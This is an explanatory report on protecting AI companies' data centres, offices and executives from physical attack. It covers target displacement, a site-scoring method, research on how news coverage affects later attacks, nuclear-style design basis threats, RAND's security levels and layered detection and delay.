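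Most of this research is about burglary, theft and street violence, and it mainly measured whether crime moved to nearby places. An attacker with a political cause may be more willing than a burglar to wait and look further for another target. That target may also be in another city, which a study of the surrounding streets would miss. CREST found only one study in which offenders switched to a different kind of target, from homes to businesses, and says this gap in the research matters for terrorism.

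Drake's figures for Northern Ireland allow a rough check on substitution in a political conflict. The IRA preferred to kill British soldiers, but they became harder to attack as the army improved its body armour and patrols. Local forces also gradually took over more of the security work. Deaths among soldiers fell from 204 in 1970–1973 to 71 in 1974–1977, while deaths among the local police and the locally recruited regiment rose from 82 to 105. Even if substitution caused all 23 extra deaths, it offset only about a sixth of the fall. The true share could be larger, because these figures leave out civilians and the less protected soldiers whom the IRA attacked in England and continental Europe. Factors other than protection may also have caused much of the fall.

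Partial substitution therefore seems the most reasonable assumption for planning. Protecting a data centre should reduce the total risk, but some of that risk may move to less protected people and places.

### Where the risk from a data centre may go

An attacker who gives up on one target chooses the next according to what they wanted from the first. Someone trying to disable a data centre might instead attack the power lines and network cables that serve it, or another site doing similar work. A thief who wants model weights has fewer substitutes, because only certain computers hold them, but may recruit an employee instead of breaking in. CREST describes a similar shift at the port of Rotterdam, where employees became involved in cocaine trafficking after security improved.

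An attacker who mainly wants a symbolic target has the widest choice. If the data centre looks too difficult to attack, the company's offices, its chief executive's home or a local official who approved the project may serve much the same purpose. An attacker with a personal grudge against one executive, however, may have no interest in a data centre, even one that is easy to enter.

The recent attacks on homes and power cables are consistent with attackers switching from better-guarded targets to easier ones, but they are weak evidence for it. No public evidence suggests that the attackers first considered a data centre and found it too well guarded. Arsonists using the Vulkangruppe name had long burned cables, so cables may simply have been their usual target.

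A company should guard its data centre even if doing so might send attackers to people's homes instead. Whenever it strengthens the main site, it should also review the security of homes, offices and power connections, and tell the grid operator and local police what is changing. RAND's *Getting Inside the Terrorist Mind* (2007) recommends a mixture of measures that defenders can adjust and move, because groups learn to avoid or overcome a fixed "fortress". For an AI company, that could mean keeping part of the guard force and budget free for whichever place comes under threat next.

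### Scoring sites and people

Security planners can compare targets using EVIL DONE, one of the best-known checklists for this purpose, by the criminologists Clarke and Newman. It covers whether a target is exposed, vital, iconic, legitimate, destructible, occupied, near and easy. ProtectUK, a British counter-terrorism advice service, explains that "legitimate" means the offender thinks the target deserves to be attacked. The book chapter *Evil Done* breaks the factors into smaller items so that different analysts will score them the same way.

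Few studies have tested whether such lists match attackers' real choices, according to Slocombe and Monaghan of Coventry University. ProtectUK reports that, in cases from Great Britain, the most useful factors included whether a target was destructible, occupied, near and easy. Two factors from a newer list, whether the target was tolerable and whether it was relevant to the offender, were also among the most useful, but "iconic" was not. Fame alone may therefore be a poor guide, so a company should consider ease of attack as well as symbolic value.

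A simple version for an AI company has six steps:

1. List the sites and people that an attacker might connect with the company, including those it does not own or employ, such as power suppliers and officials who approved its projects.
2. Score each from 1 to 5 for disabling value: how much of the company's work would stop, and for how long.
3. Score each from 1 to 5 for symbolic value. Do strangers know the name? Have threats mentioned it? Do opponents blame it for something? Would the public understand an attack on it without any explanation?
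4. Score each from 1 to 5 for ease, considering public access, existing protection, and how quickly help would arrive.
5. Multiply the ease score by whichever of the other two scores is higher. An average would hide a target that matters greatly to one sort of attacker and hardly at all to another.
6. Repeat the exercise whenever protection changes or a new threat appears.

Two people should do the scoring separately and then discuss where they differ. The scores below are invented, for an imaginary company.

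| Site or person | Disabling value | Symbolic value | Ease | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data centre | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Headquarters | 2 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Chief executive at home | 1 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Substation serving the data centre | 4 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Small rented computing hall | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The chief executive's home ranks first only because the company counted symbolic value. Multiplying ease by disabling value alone would have put it last, with a score of 4. If protecting the home lowers its ease score from 4 to 2, its overall score drops to 10, and the headquarters, at 15, becomes the next place to examine.

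The scores are useful only for ranking. A score of 20 does not mean an attack is twice as likely as at a score of 10. The scores also do not measure how much an attack would harm people, so a low score does not justify leaving staff unprotected. The company should restrict access to the finished list, because the list would save an attacker a lot of research.

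## What news coverage does to later attacks

An attacker who cannot do much damage can still get on the news, and in a symbolic attack, coverage may be the main aim. Economists and criminologists have tried for decades to measure whether coverage of one attack leads to others. They agree more about the effects of covering suicide than about the effects of covering terrorism or mass shootings. There have been too few attacks on AI companies for such a study, so editors and company spokespeople have to rely on research on other violence.

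### How coverage could lead to another attack

Coverage may reward attackers. A group that wants to frighten the public or find recruits gets an audience it could not afford to buy, and a second attack may get a bigger one because reporters are already following the story. Coverage may also give people someone to imitate, or teach them which methods work. Less coverage overall would reduce the reward, less coverage of the attacker would discourage imitation, and fewer technical details would teach later attackers less.

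Some attackers have predecessors in mind. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* reports that the man who attacked a synagogue in Poway, California, in 2019 mentioned the earlier Pittsburgh attacker five times in his manifesto. The man who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022 wrote the Pittsburgh attacker's name on his gun. There may be a similar link in the Altman case. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) cites an earlier Wall Street Journal report that the accused man had called online for "Luigi-ing" technology executives, presumably a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024.

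Such references do not show that the later attackers would otherwise have done nothing. In *When severe violence becomes a script*, a paper on mothers who kill their children during psychosis, Mohiyeddini (2026) argues that media stories mostly influence the form of violence and seldom create the motive. People already inclined to violence also seek out such stories, so the fact that an attacker had read one is weak evidence that it led to the attack.

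Mohiyeddini's main example is the 2002 trial of Andrea Yates, who had drowned her five children. The prosecution's expert testified that a television drama with much the same plot had aired shortly before the killings, and prosecutors suggested that she had copied it. The story was plausible, but nobody had checked it before the jury heard it. No such episode existed, and an appeal court overturned the conviction in 2005.

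### Coverage of terrorism

The effect of coverage is hard to isolate because a country sliding into civil war gets both more articles and more attacks. Jetter (2017), in *The effect of media attention on terrorism*, tried to address this using 61,132 attack days in 201 countries between 1970 and 2012. For each attack day, he counted the New York Times articles that mentioned the country, subtracted the country's daily average, and then counted the attacks there over the next week. Once he allowed for differences between countries, an ordinary regression showed no significant relationship between coverage and later attacks.

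Jetter then looked at one-day natural disasters in the United States, which took newspaper space away from terrorism. A storm in Tennessee can reduce coverage of a bombing in Iraq, but it presumably gives the bombers no other reason to change their plans. Other things being equal, a disaster reduced coverage by about 0.36 articles, and there were about 0.5 fewer attacks in the following week. Dividing the second number by the first gives his main result, about 1.4 more attacks for each extra article. He found no sign that groups had merely postponed their attacks.

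The estimate relies heavily on the disasters, which coincided with only 2.5% of the attack days. It probably also exaggerates the effect of one article. A disaster that displaces an attack from the New York Times displaces it from other newspapers and broadcasts too, but the division attributes the whole effect to the Times. The count is also crude, because an article about Iraqi oil counts as much as one about a bombing. Above all, an average attack day in these data was followed by five more attacks in the same country within a week. This is the pattern of an armed conflict, so the figure of 1.4 can't be applied to a lone arsonist in California.

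Jetter (2019), in *The inadvertent consequences of al-Qaeda news coverage*, used a similar method to study coverage by four American television networks and two newspapers. He estimated that an average amount of al-Qaeda coverage caused 0.2 to 0.3 attacks by the group per day over the next one to four weeks. Attacks in Iraq and attacks that need little planning accounted for the effect. The finding about planning makes sense, because few people could organise a complicated attack within weeks of seeing the news. It is also the most relevant to AI companies, since most of their recent attackers used simple means.

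Other researchers have tested only whether coverage helps to predict attacks. In *Blood and ink! The common-interest-game between terrorists and the media*, Rohner and Frey (2007) modelled terrorists and the media as having a common interest, then found that past coverage helped to predict terrorism and past terrorism helped to predict coverage. Economists call this Granger causality, but it does not show that either one caused the other, because a war, for example, could cause both. Jetter notes that they had only 87 monthly observations.

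*Can News Draw Blood?* (Beckmann, Dewenter and Thomas, 2017) applied the same kind of test to nearly 1.8 million items from nine television news programmes. When terrorism took up a larger share of the news, more people died in attacks within weeks, but the number of attacks rose only over periods of three months or more. In Jetter's newspaper data, the number of attacks rose within a week. The studies agree that coverage probably encourages terrorism, but differ on how quickly it does so and on whether attacks first become more frequent or deadlier.

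### Coverage of mass shootings

Mass shooters usually act alone, so they resemble the recent attackers of AI companies more than al-Qaeda does. *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2015) studied 176 American shootings between 2006 and 2013 in which at least four people died. It estimated that each one led to about 0.3 more (plausible range 0.12 to 0.56), and that the effect lasted 13 days on average. For school shootings, the estimate was 0.22 more per shooting.

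The team found no significant effect for shootings that killed three or fewer people, and suggested that these are less contagious because they are less sensational. This argument is weak because the estimate for the smaller shootings, 0.28, was almost the same as for the larger ones, although its uncertainty range reached zero. The team also did not test whether news coverage caused the clustering, as The Trace (2023), a news site about gun violence, points out.

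In *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, Lankford and Tomek compared the killings from those years with 500 simulations using random dates. They found no evidence of short-term contagion, though they thought longer-term copying was possible. *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (Diouane and Silver, 2026) reports that Towers later attributed the difference between her findings and her critics' to their method of grouping the dates into blocks. In 2021, Fox and colleagues modelled shootings and news coverage together. They found that shootings produced a great deal of coverage, but that the coverage had little detectable short-term effect on shootings.

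Newer work has not settled the matter. *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion of mass killing* (Hornberger, King and Jacobson, 2025) found no prominent contagion, only some evidence of a subtle effect. Diouane and Silver examined 200 public mass shootings since 1966 to see whether an attacker's survival affected later shootings. They estimated that each shooting with a surviving attacker led to 0.34 later shootings in which the attacker died, over a timescale of about 20 days. They found no significant effect in the other direction. They attribute this to investigations and trials, which keep a survivor in the news for longer.

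That explanation is plausible, but the two researchers did not measure coverage. When they analysed only the shootings from 2000 onwards, the timescale fell from 20 days to about four, so 200 shootings are probably too few for a stable estimate. If they are right, however, coverage of each court hearing in the Altman case could prompt further attacks, as could coverage of the attack itself.

Anniversaries provide a different test because they bring an old shooting back to public attention without a new one. Jetter and Walker (2022), in *News coverage and mass shootings in the US*, found that mass shootings were more likely after the anniversaries of the deadliest ones. This supports imitation over a common cause, such as the season, as the explanation for clusters. Imitation can also take years. Diouane and Silver cite a study of copycat shooters who struck on average about eight years after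 their role models, so a test limited to the two weeks after an attack would miss nearly all of them.

A contagion effect of the size Towers and colleagues estimated would still matter to a security manager. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten AI laboratories has a 2% chance of being attacked in an ordinary fortnight. If a widely reported attack then leads to 0.3 more on average, all within two weeks and spread evenly over the ten, each laboratory's risk for that fortnight rises from 2% to about 5%. That might justify extra guards for the fortnight, but not a permanent change.

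Ellis and colleagues report that five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was going to be killed. The incident ended without violence or an arrest. It may have been unrelated to the earlier news, but a guard who had heard about the attack would at least have been alert.

### What happened on the Vienna underground

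The best evidence that journalists can prevent deaths by changing what they write comes from the reporting of suicide. In the mid-1980s suicides on the Vienna underground rose sharply, and local newspapers covered them dramatically. In 1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention gave journalists guidelines that discouraged sensational headlines, photographs, simple explanations and details of the method. Newspapers largely followed them. Suicides and attempts on the underground fell by roughly 80% between the first and second halves of that year, and stayed low for years.

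The numbers were small, and an unusual peak might have fallen by itself, but the result fits the wider research. Mohiyeddini cites a meta-analysis in which suicides rose by about 13% in the one to two months after reports of a celebrity's suicide, with a further increase in suicides by the same method. Suicides tended to rise after reports that described methods and fall after reports about people who coped with a crisis.

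The advice to leave out the method is probably the part that applies best to political violence, because an attacker also needs to know what works. The rest applies less well. A handful of Viennese newspapers could agree on restraint, but an attacker today can post a statement or a video without any newspaper. A political attack also raises questions about policing and public safety that a private death usually does not. Restraint might even backfire. If attackers compete for attention, as Beckmann and colleagues suspect, a group that gets no coverage for a small fire might try something worse.

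### What publicity is good for

Publicity can also help catch attackers. Theodore Kaczynski promised to stop killing if a major newspaper printed his 35,000-word essay against industrial society. The Washington Post printed it in September 1995, sharing the cost with the New York Times, after the attorney general and the director of the FBI recommended publication. Kaczynski's brother David recognised the ideas and some of the phrasing, and contacted the FBI through a lawyer. Agents arrested Kaczynski in April 1996, almost eighteen years after his first bomb.

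This is a strong argument for publishing a text when its author is unknown and investigators want the public's help, but not when the suspect is already in custody. Publication also had a drawback, because the essay found admirers, including the Mexican group that attacked scientists in 2011, though some of them would probably have come across it anyway.

The public also has a right to know about risks and failures. Residents near a burned cable need to know when the heating will return, and employees need to know whether their office is under threat. Customers and neighbours have good reason to want to know if an operator ignored an alarm, which the operator may not want to disclose. There is no public register of attacks on data centres, so news reports are often the only record other operators can learn from. If newspapers left out attacks altogether, they would shield careless companies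 from scrutiny as well as help protect others from later attacks.

### The dispute over who encouraged the attack on Altman

Days before the April 2026 attack, the New Yorker published an article questioning Altman's trustworthiness. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz had interviewed more than 100 people for it, according to Dataconomy. Hours after the attack, Altman published a post calling the article "incendiary" and saying he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", TechRadar's *Sam Altman's weekend* reported. In the same post, he called fear and anxiety about AI justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to Fortune. He later said "incendiary" was a bad choice of word, The Verge reported.

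Others blamed people who warn that AI could cause human extinction, whom their opponents call "doomers". Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, wrote that the people giving these warnings should look seriously at what they had "helped incite". He called the attack the logical outcome of saying that everyone will die if anyone builds such AI, a reference to a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, by the investor Garry Tan, described the attack as the predictable end of an ideology and the accused man as a member of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development.

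PauseAI rejected this. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns all violence and harassment, and says the man had joined a public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that PauseAI and Stop AI, a separate group, both said he had never been a member. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, another organisation concerned with AI risk, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). The newsletter Stranger Than defended the press, arguing that questioning powerful people is different from inflaming the public, and that Altman's own account of AI's importance makes OpenAI's leadership a public matter.

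The accusation against the New Yorker is weak because its article appeared only days before the attack, and the judge who kept the accused man in custody cited how long he had spent planning. The article might have affected the timing, but only if he had read it.

The case for blaming the extinction warnings is stronger. An online account in the man's name carried posts about human extinction, which the FBI was still examining in April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If he wrote them, the warnings probably influenced his choice of target. It is much harder to say whether he would have been peaceful without them. His lawyers say he was in a mental health crisis, and he might have fixed on some other cause. Many people have heard the same warnings without attacking anyone. The studies of terrorism and mass shootings do not help answer this, because they measured attention to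 violence, not criticism of companies or warnings about technology.

Krishnan's argument about logic also leaves out a step. Someone certain that AI will kill everyone would still need a reason to think that attacking one executive would prevent it. Other companies would carry on, and the public would probably turn against the cause. But an unstable reader may not think that far, so it matters how people phrase such warnings. Unlike arguing that a technology is dangerous, calling a named person a murderer gives a violent reader someone to blame.

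Asking people to stop warning about extinction would be a mistake, because if the risk is real, their silence could lead to far more deaths than it would prevent. Altman himself signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### Rules for editors and spokespeople

Laws against reporting on attacks would be the wrong remedy, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has noted that the US constitution would probably forbid them. Voluntary restraint is more realistic, but the evidence for it is much stronger for some editorial decisions than for others.

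Some campaigners want the press never to name attackers. Route Fifty's *Mass Shootings in America Are Spreading Like a Disease* (2017) doubts that readers would accept this, and describes a compromise from the magazine Mother Jones: use the name sparingly, print fewer portraits, and refuse photographs that glorify the attacker. That is sensible for newspapers, which have to report on trials, but a company's own statement rarely needs the name. The evidence for withholding names is mainly that attackers have cited their predecessors by name, and withholding them has not been proven to reduce attacks. When a suspect is on the run, however, the police need the name and face to circulate as widely as possible.

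An editor covering an attacker's manifesto can explain the motive in a few sentences and quote a little, without printing or linking to the whole text. The manifestos from Poway and Buffalo suggest that attackers write such texts partly for future attackers. An editor might make an exception when investigators ask for publication because they cannot identify the author, as they did with Kaczynski's essay.

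Reports of damage should cover who was hurt, which services stopped and when they will return. They should leave out how the attacker got in, which part failed and why it was hard to replace. This rule has the best support of any here, though only by analogy, from the research on suicide methods. Companies should also say when an attack failed to interrupt service, because that denies the attacker a success, but the claim must be true. If a company plays down an outage its customers can see, they will be less likely to believe its next warning.

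Announcing new security is worthwhile if the announcement stays general. Research on hijackings and ordinary crime favours visible protection whose limits offenders don't know. A spokesperson can therefore say that the company has increased security, without claiming that any site is impregnable or revealing the number of guards, their hours or which sites received no extra protection.

Refusing to confirm where a large data centre is achieves little, because planning records and satellite images already show it, and secrecy may anger neighbours who want to know about noise, water and power. This advice rests on common sense, as the effect of publishing an address on later attacks is unknown. Companies can still ask planning authorities to keep floor plans, cable routes and guard posts out of public files where the law allows, and they should not say which building holds model weights.

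Home addresses need stricter treatment, even when a determined person could find them. A newspaper or website that compiles a list of executives' addresses, like the one allegedly carried by the man accused of attacking Altman's home, saves an attacker the work of finding them. Family photographs are harder to judge. After the attack, Altman published one of his husband and child, hoping it would dissuade the next attacker. The photograph may have won him sympathy, but it also helps strangers recognise his family.

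## Deciding which attacks a site must withstand

Even if a company knows who is likely to attack it and where, it must still decide how strong an attacker each site should be able to stop. Nuclear regulators specify this in a design basis threat, a written description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat. Without one, architects have to guess how strong a wall should be, and security exercises have no agreed standard for passing.

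### What a design basis threat contains

Design basis threats have been part of American nuclear rules since 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. The commission licenses the country's civilian nuclear plants. The short, public legal text, *Purpose and scope* in the Code of Federal Regulations, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die and know the plant well enough to find the equipment that matters. They may come in one group or several, with automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles. An employee may help them by passing on information or taking part. Plants must also prepare for an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks.

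The rule in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) does not state how many attackers a nuclear plant must withstand. The commission keeps that number, the specific weapons and the sizes of bombs in restricted documents because they would help an attacker plan. Its staff can also update these details after a threat review without rewriting the rule, but outsiders cannot check them. During the 2007 revision, critics accused the commission of making rules in secret and complained that the nuclear industry had seen drafts they had not. The commission replied that the industry's representative had the necessary clearance and a need to know, and that the public could still argue about how many attackers a plant should face.

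To choose the number of attackers, the commission's staff studied the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks, including a few unusually large ones. They also looked at attacks on guarded sites and at terrorists' training manuals, but the result still depended on judgement. Some critics wanted plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on 11 September 2001. The commission pointed out that one government report had counted four separate hijackings that day, while the FBI had counted a single act by four teams. If the hijackings are counted separately, the largest group had five people. An AI company has far fewer cases to work from, so its figure will depend even more on judgement.

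### Where the operator's duty ends

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines the threat a site must withstand as the largest attacking force that private guards can reasonably be expected to defend against. Critics suspected that the commission chose this standard to limit costs. The commission denied it and said the law forbids it to consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate. It attributed the standard to legal limits on private guards, who cannot have the most powerful military weapons.

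The test is slightly odd because it makes the threat depend partly on the defender. If guards gained better weapons, the commission could require them to defeat a stronger attacker even if no real attacker had changed. This is tolerable in nuclear regulation because plant owners do not write the threat description themselves. An AI company that defined its threat as whatever its present guards could handle would always find its security good enough. AI companies should therefore describe the attackers before they look at their existing protection.

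In 1967, when some people feared that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida, American regulators made clear that owners did not have to defend against foreign armed forces. The rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, exempts owners from defending against any enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". A plant must still defeat any attack that fits the design basis threat, whoever is behind it, because that threat is defined by what attackers can do. The commission also says that an attack can exceed the design basis threat without coming from an enemy of the state.

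Judging attackers by capability also makes more sense for data centres. Polish prosecutors allege that two men set fire to a Starlink station for Russian intelligence, but to a guard at the fence they would have looked like any other arsonists. An operator has to prepare for arson even if a foreign government might be paying for it.

Attacks from the air were the most disputed part of the 2007 revision. Of the 919 public comments, about 820 were requests for the commission to consider steel barriers against aircraft, or something similar. The commission declined and left active defence to the armed forces and the aviation authorities, so operators had no duty to stop an air attack. But it had already ordered them to prepare to keep their reactors and spent fuel cool after losing large areas of a plant to fire or explosion. The commission also refused to define exactly where the guards' job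 ended and the government's began, and it expected guards facing a stronger force to keep responding as well as they could.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would keep the design basis threat for nuclear plants but no longer require them to have at least ten armed responders. With the commission's approval, plants could rely entirely on police or other armed responders from outside. Edwin Lyman, a longtime campaigner for nuclear security, objected to the change in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026). He argued that local police have other priorities, may arrive late, and lack the training and resources to handle an attack on a plant. Most data centres already depend on the police, so his objection applies to them too.

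### RAND's five security levels

The closest equivalent for AI laboratories is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main physical measures it adds |
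|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | The ordinary security of a cloud provider's data centre |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Guards, entry for authorised people only, visitor records, office security |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders | Guards or locks at all times, searches for intruders and hidden devices, tests of physical access |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | More guards, detailed records of all access, a ban on devices near the weights |
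| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters, strict device inspections, protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material |

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 security was not yet possible.

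Two years later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) set out a level 5 design, for sites that run trained models rather than train them, that builders could start on with proven technology. It divides the computers into strictly separate parts and uses links that carry data in only one direction. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, software that stays fixed, and tight restrictions on who can enter, so RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Level 5 now looks attainable for a few special buildings but remains impractical for most commercial services, and nobody has yet shown that a finished site works.

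Other work has extended the levels or tried to put them into practice. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* called for a national effort to reach the top level. The version published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, covers facilities and people as well as hardware and software. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) used the levels to illustrate how security rules could become stricter over time, and suggested that companies might need help from intelligence agencies at levels 4 and 5. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* set out a similar scale for research secrets, which are harder to guard because an employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation.

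### Why a scale for theft fits sabotage poorly

RAND's 2024 study deals only with the theft of weights and explicitly leaves out keeping a model available, so its levels are not a general measure of security.

The scale ranks attackers by their resources and skill, mostly in hacking, but starting a fire takes very little of either. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters would probably count as an amateur on this scale. Yet office security first appears at level 2, and protection for executives only at level 5. That order is reasonable for defending against a foreign agency that targets people with access to the weights, but it doesn't help an executive whom a stranger wants to hurt.

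The levels also concentrate on the systems that hold the weights, although a saboteur can stop a data centre from outside the computing hall. Some measures against theft make sabotage more harmful. RAND advises keeping weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, but a company recovering from a fire will want a copy somewhere else. At level 5, security takes priority over availability, so engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

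The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the most common existing standards were not designed for sites that train AI models. For now, a company can use RAND's levels for theft, but it has to write its own description of the people who might attack its staff or buildings.

### Writing the description

Imagine an AI company with 400 staff in a shared city building and one large campus in a rural county. Police usually reach the office in six minutes and the campus in 25. These figures, and the ones in the table below, are invented. The company could proceed as follows:

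1. List what an attacker could harm. Here that means the staff, the model weights, the computing halls and the service to customers.
2. Rank the losses by how serious they are and whether the company could recover from them. Here deaths and stolen weights come first, then a burned hall, then an outage of a few hours.
3. Describe each type of attacker: how many people, what they bring, what they know about the site, whether an employee helps them, and whether they care about getting caught.
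4. Decide what the company will do about each attacker at each site. It should defeat alone those whom its own staff can stop lawfully and safely. Others it should hold until the police arrive. The rest it must leave to the state, with a plan to protect people and recover afterwards.
5. Have a senior manager sign the result and set a date for the next review.

| Attacker | Assumptions | City office | Rural campus |
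|---|---|---|---|
| Trespasser | One or two people, unarmed, with no knowledge of the site | Defeat alone | Defeat alone |
| Lone attacker | One person with a weapon or the means to start a fire, who knows only what is public | Hold until police arrive | Hold until police arrive, and fight any fire at once |
| Organised saboteurs | Four people who have studied the site, perhaps paid by a foreign state | Hold until police arrive, and move staff to safety | Hold outside the computing halls until police arrive, and recover from damage to outdoor equipment |
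| Foreign intelligence service | Skilled thieves with help from an employee, who want nobody to notice | Defeat alone up to RAND's level 3, and seek state help above it | The same |
| Armed forces | Missiles or military drones, with little warning | Leave to the state, shelter staff, and recover | Leave to the state, shelter staff, and move work to another site |

The company then has to check that each entry is true. Suppose its barriers would hold a lone attacker for ten minutes after a guard confirms the alarm, and the police need six minutes to respond at the office but 25 at the campus. The barriers would then hold long enough at the office but not at the campus. The company could add barriers, arrange for armed help closer by, or reduce what the attacker could reach before help arrives. If it does none of these, it should change the campus's entry from "hold" to "recover" and tell whoever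 signed the document that the campus cannot stop this attacker.

The entry for saboteurs at the campus separates outdoor equipment from the halls because the losses differ. The company can replace outdoor equipment, so it may decide not to defend every outdoor machine to the same standard as the halls, where people work and the model weights are stored. Staff still need a way to escape from the machines it does not defend to that standard.

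Police response times matter little against a quiet theft, so RAND's scale is more useful for planning against the intelligence service. The company might require level 3 now and level 4 before it trains a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. It needs to decide this early because some measures for the higher levels take years and affect the layout of a data centre.

The table includes armed forces because of the Iranian strikes in the Gulf and because, as *AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues, sites that train or run military AI could plausibly become targets. The company can still choose which countries it builds in, whether it takes military work, and whether to put everything it needs on one campus.

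A real company would add a column for executives' homes, where the lone attacker is the main concern. It would also split the document in two, much as the nuclear regulator does. Architects, tenants and the local police could read the general description, but only a few people would see the exact numbers and the list of attackers the site cannot stop.

A yearly review of the table is a sensible minimum. The company should also review it promptly after a specific threat, an attack on a similar company, the arrival of a much more capable model, or a cut in the number of local police, because any of these could immediately make an entry wrong.

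### Planning for the last attack, or for every attack

At the start of 2025, a company that based its plans only on recent attacks on American data centres and AI companies would have found little besides Seth Pendley's failed bomb plot. It might have prepared for a bomb at a data centre and ignored the threats to executives' homes and from military drones, both of which mattered within 18 months.

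A company's own record of no attacks is even weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten sites each go five years without an attack, for a total of 50 site-years. If the true risk at each site were 6% a year, the chance of seeing no attacks in that time would be 0.94 to the power of 50, or about 5%. The record therefore makes a risk above 6% unlikely, but it is quite consistent with a risk of 2% or 3%. At 3%, the ten sites together would suffer roughly one attack every three years.

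Nuclear regulators have also struggled with outdated planning. Before the changes that followed September 2001, the sabotage rule did not explicitly require plants to defend against several groups at once. In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, complained in its *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* that the commission's rules still reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". He was arguing for more flexible rules, so outdated planning can evidently waste effort as well as miss dangers. A better approach, which the commission described in 2007, is to consider tactics that possible attackers have used, discussed or trained for. For an AI company, that would include threats posted online and attacks on similar targets, such as power cables and satellite stations.

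The opposite error is to plan for the worst attacker anyone can imagine. The commission rejected this approach because someone can always imagine ten more attackers or a bigger bomb, so no design would ever pass. Managers may then spend heavily on one dramatic threat, such as a missile, while leaving a side door at the office unlocked. Or they may decide that nothing works and do very little.

Setting a limit means accepting that some attacks would succeed, and managers under pressure to save money will be tempted to set it too low. The document should therefore give the reason for each limit. For example, a site has good reason to leave missile attacks to the state, because its guards cannot lawfully stop a missile. The lack of past attacks at the site and the weakness of its present fence are not good reasons for a limit.

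## Designing detection, delay and response

Once a company has described the attackers a site must stop, its designers decide where to put the sensors, barriers and guards. They usually arrange them in layers, so that an intruder who gets through one meets another. Adding layers does not always improve protection, because a sensor may trip too late for responders to arrive in time, and a barrier gives them more time only if it delays the intruder after detection. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories developed a simple calculation for working out which layers help to stop an attack in progress.

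### The layers from site to rack

A site's location is hard to change later. CENELEC's *EN 50600-2-1:2021*, the buildings part of the European data centre standard, therefore covers location and neighbouring sites as well as construction. On a large plot, designers can also keep the computing halls well away from public roads. A US military design handbook, *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, recommends putting critical assets deep inside a building, behind as many barriers as possible. That works for computing halls but not for the cooling machines, which have to stand outdoors.

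Bollards, ditches and heavy gates keep vehicles away from the buildings. They protect against ramming and force intruders to continue on foot, which adds useful delay if a guard has already noticed them. The weak spot is usually the gate, which guards may leave open during a busy morning of deliveries. Builders also sometimes remove a stretch of barrier for construction traffic and don't put it back. A campus that grows in stages may be partly a building site for years, so someone has to check the barriers after every stage.

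A plain fence marks the boundary and stops people from wandering in. It contributes to detection only if it has sensors and a guard can see what set them off. The usual problem is false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wind and animals trip the sensors 20 times a night and a real intruder comes once in ten years. The guards would have to check about 73,000 false alarms for every real one, and few would keep checking carefully. Making the sensors less sensitive reduces false alarms but makes them more likely to miss an intruder, so it is usually better to remove the causes, such as loose panels and overgrown bushes.

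Cameras help guards dismiss false alarms quickly, provided the right picture appears on a screen as soon as a sensor trips. A guard watching fifty screens for hours will miss things, and a camera nobody watches only provides evidence for the police afterwards. According to NPSA, good lighting also helps guards, and a tracking system can help responders after the first alarm.

The building's walls and doors usually provide the first substantial delay. Data centres need a lot of air and water, so they have more large openings than most buildings. NPSA recommends grilles or cages on any duct or drain wide enough for a person, and mesh over smaller ones through which someone could pass material out of a secure area. Doors mostly fail because staff prop them open, perhaps for a delivery or because the badge reader is slow. A propped door provides no delay, and no detection either if the guards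 have got used to ignoring its alarm. Reprimands probably help less than finding out why people prop the door and giving them a convenient alternative.

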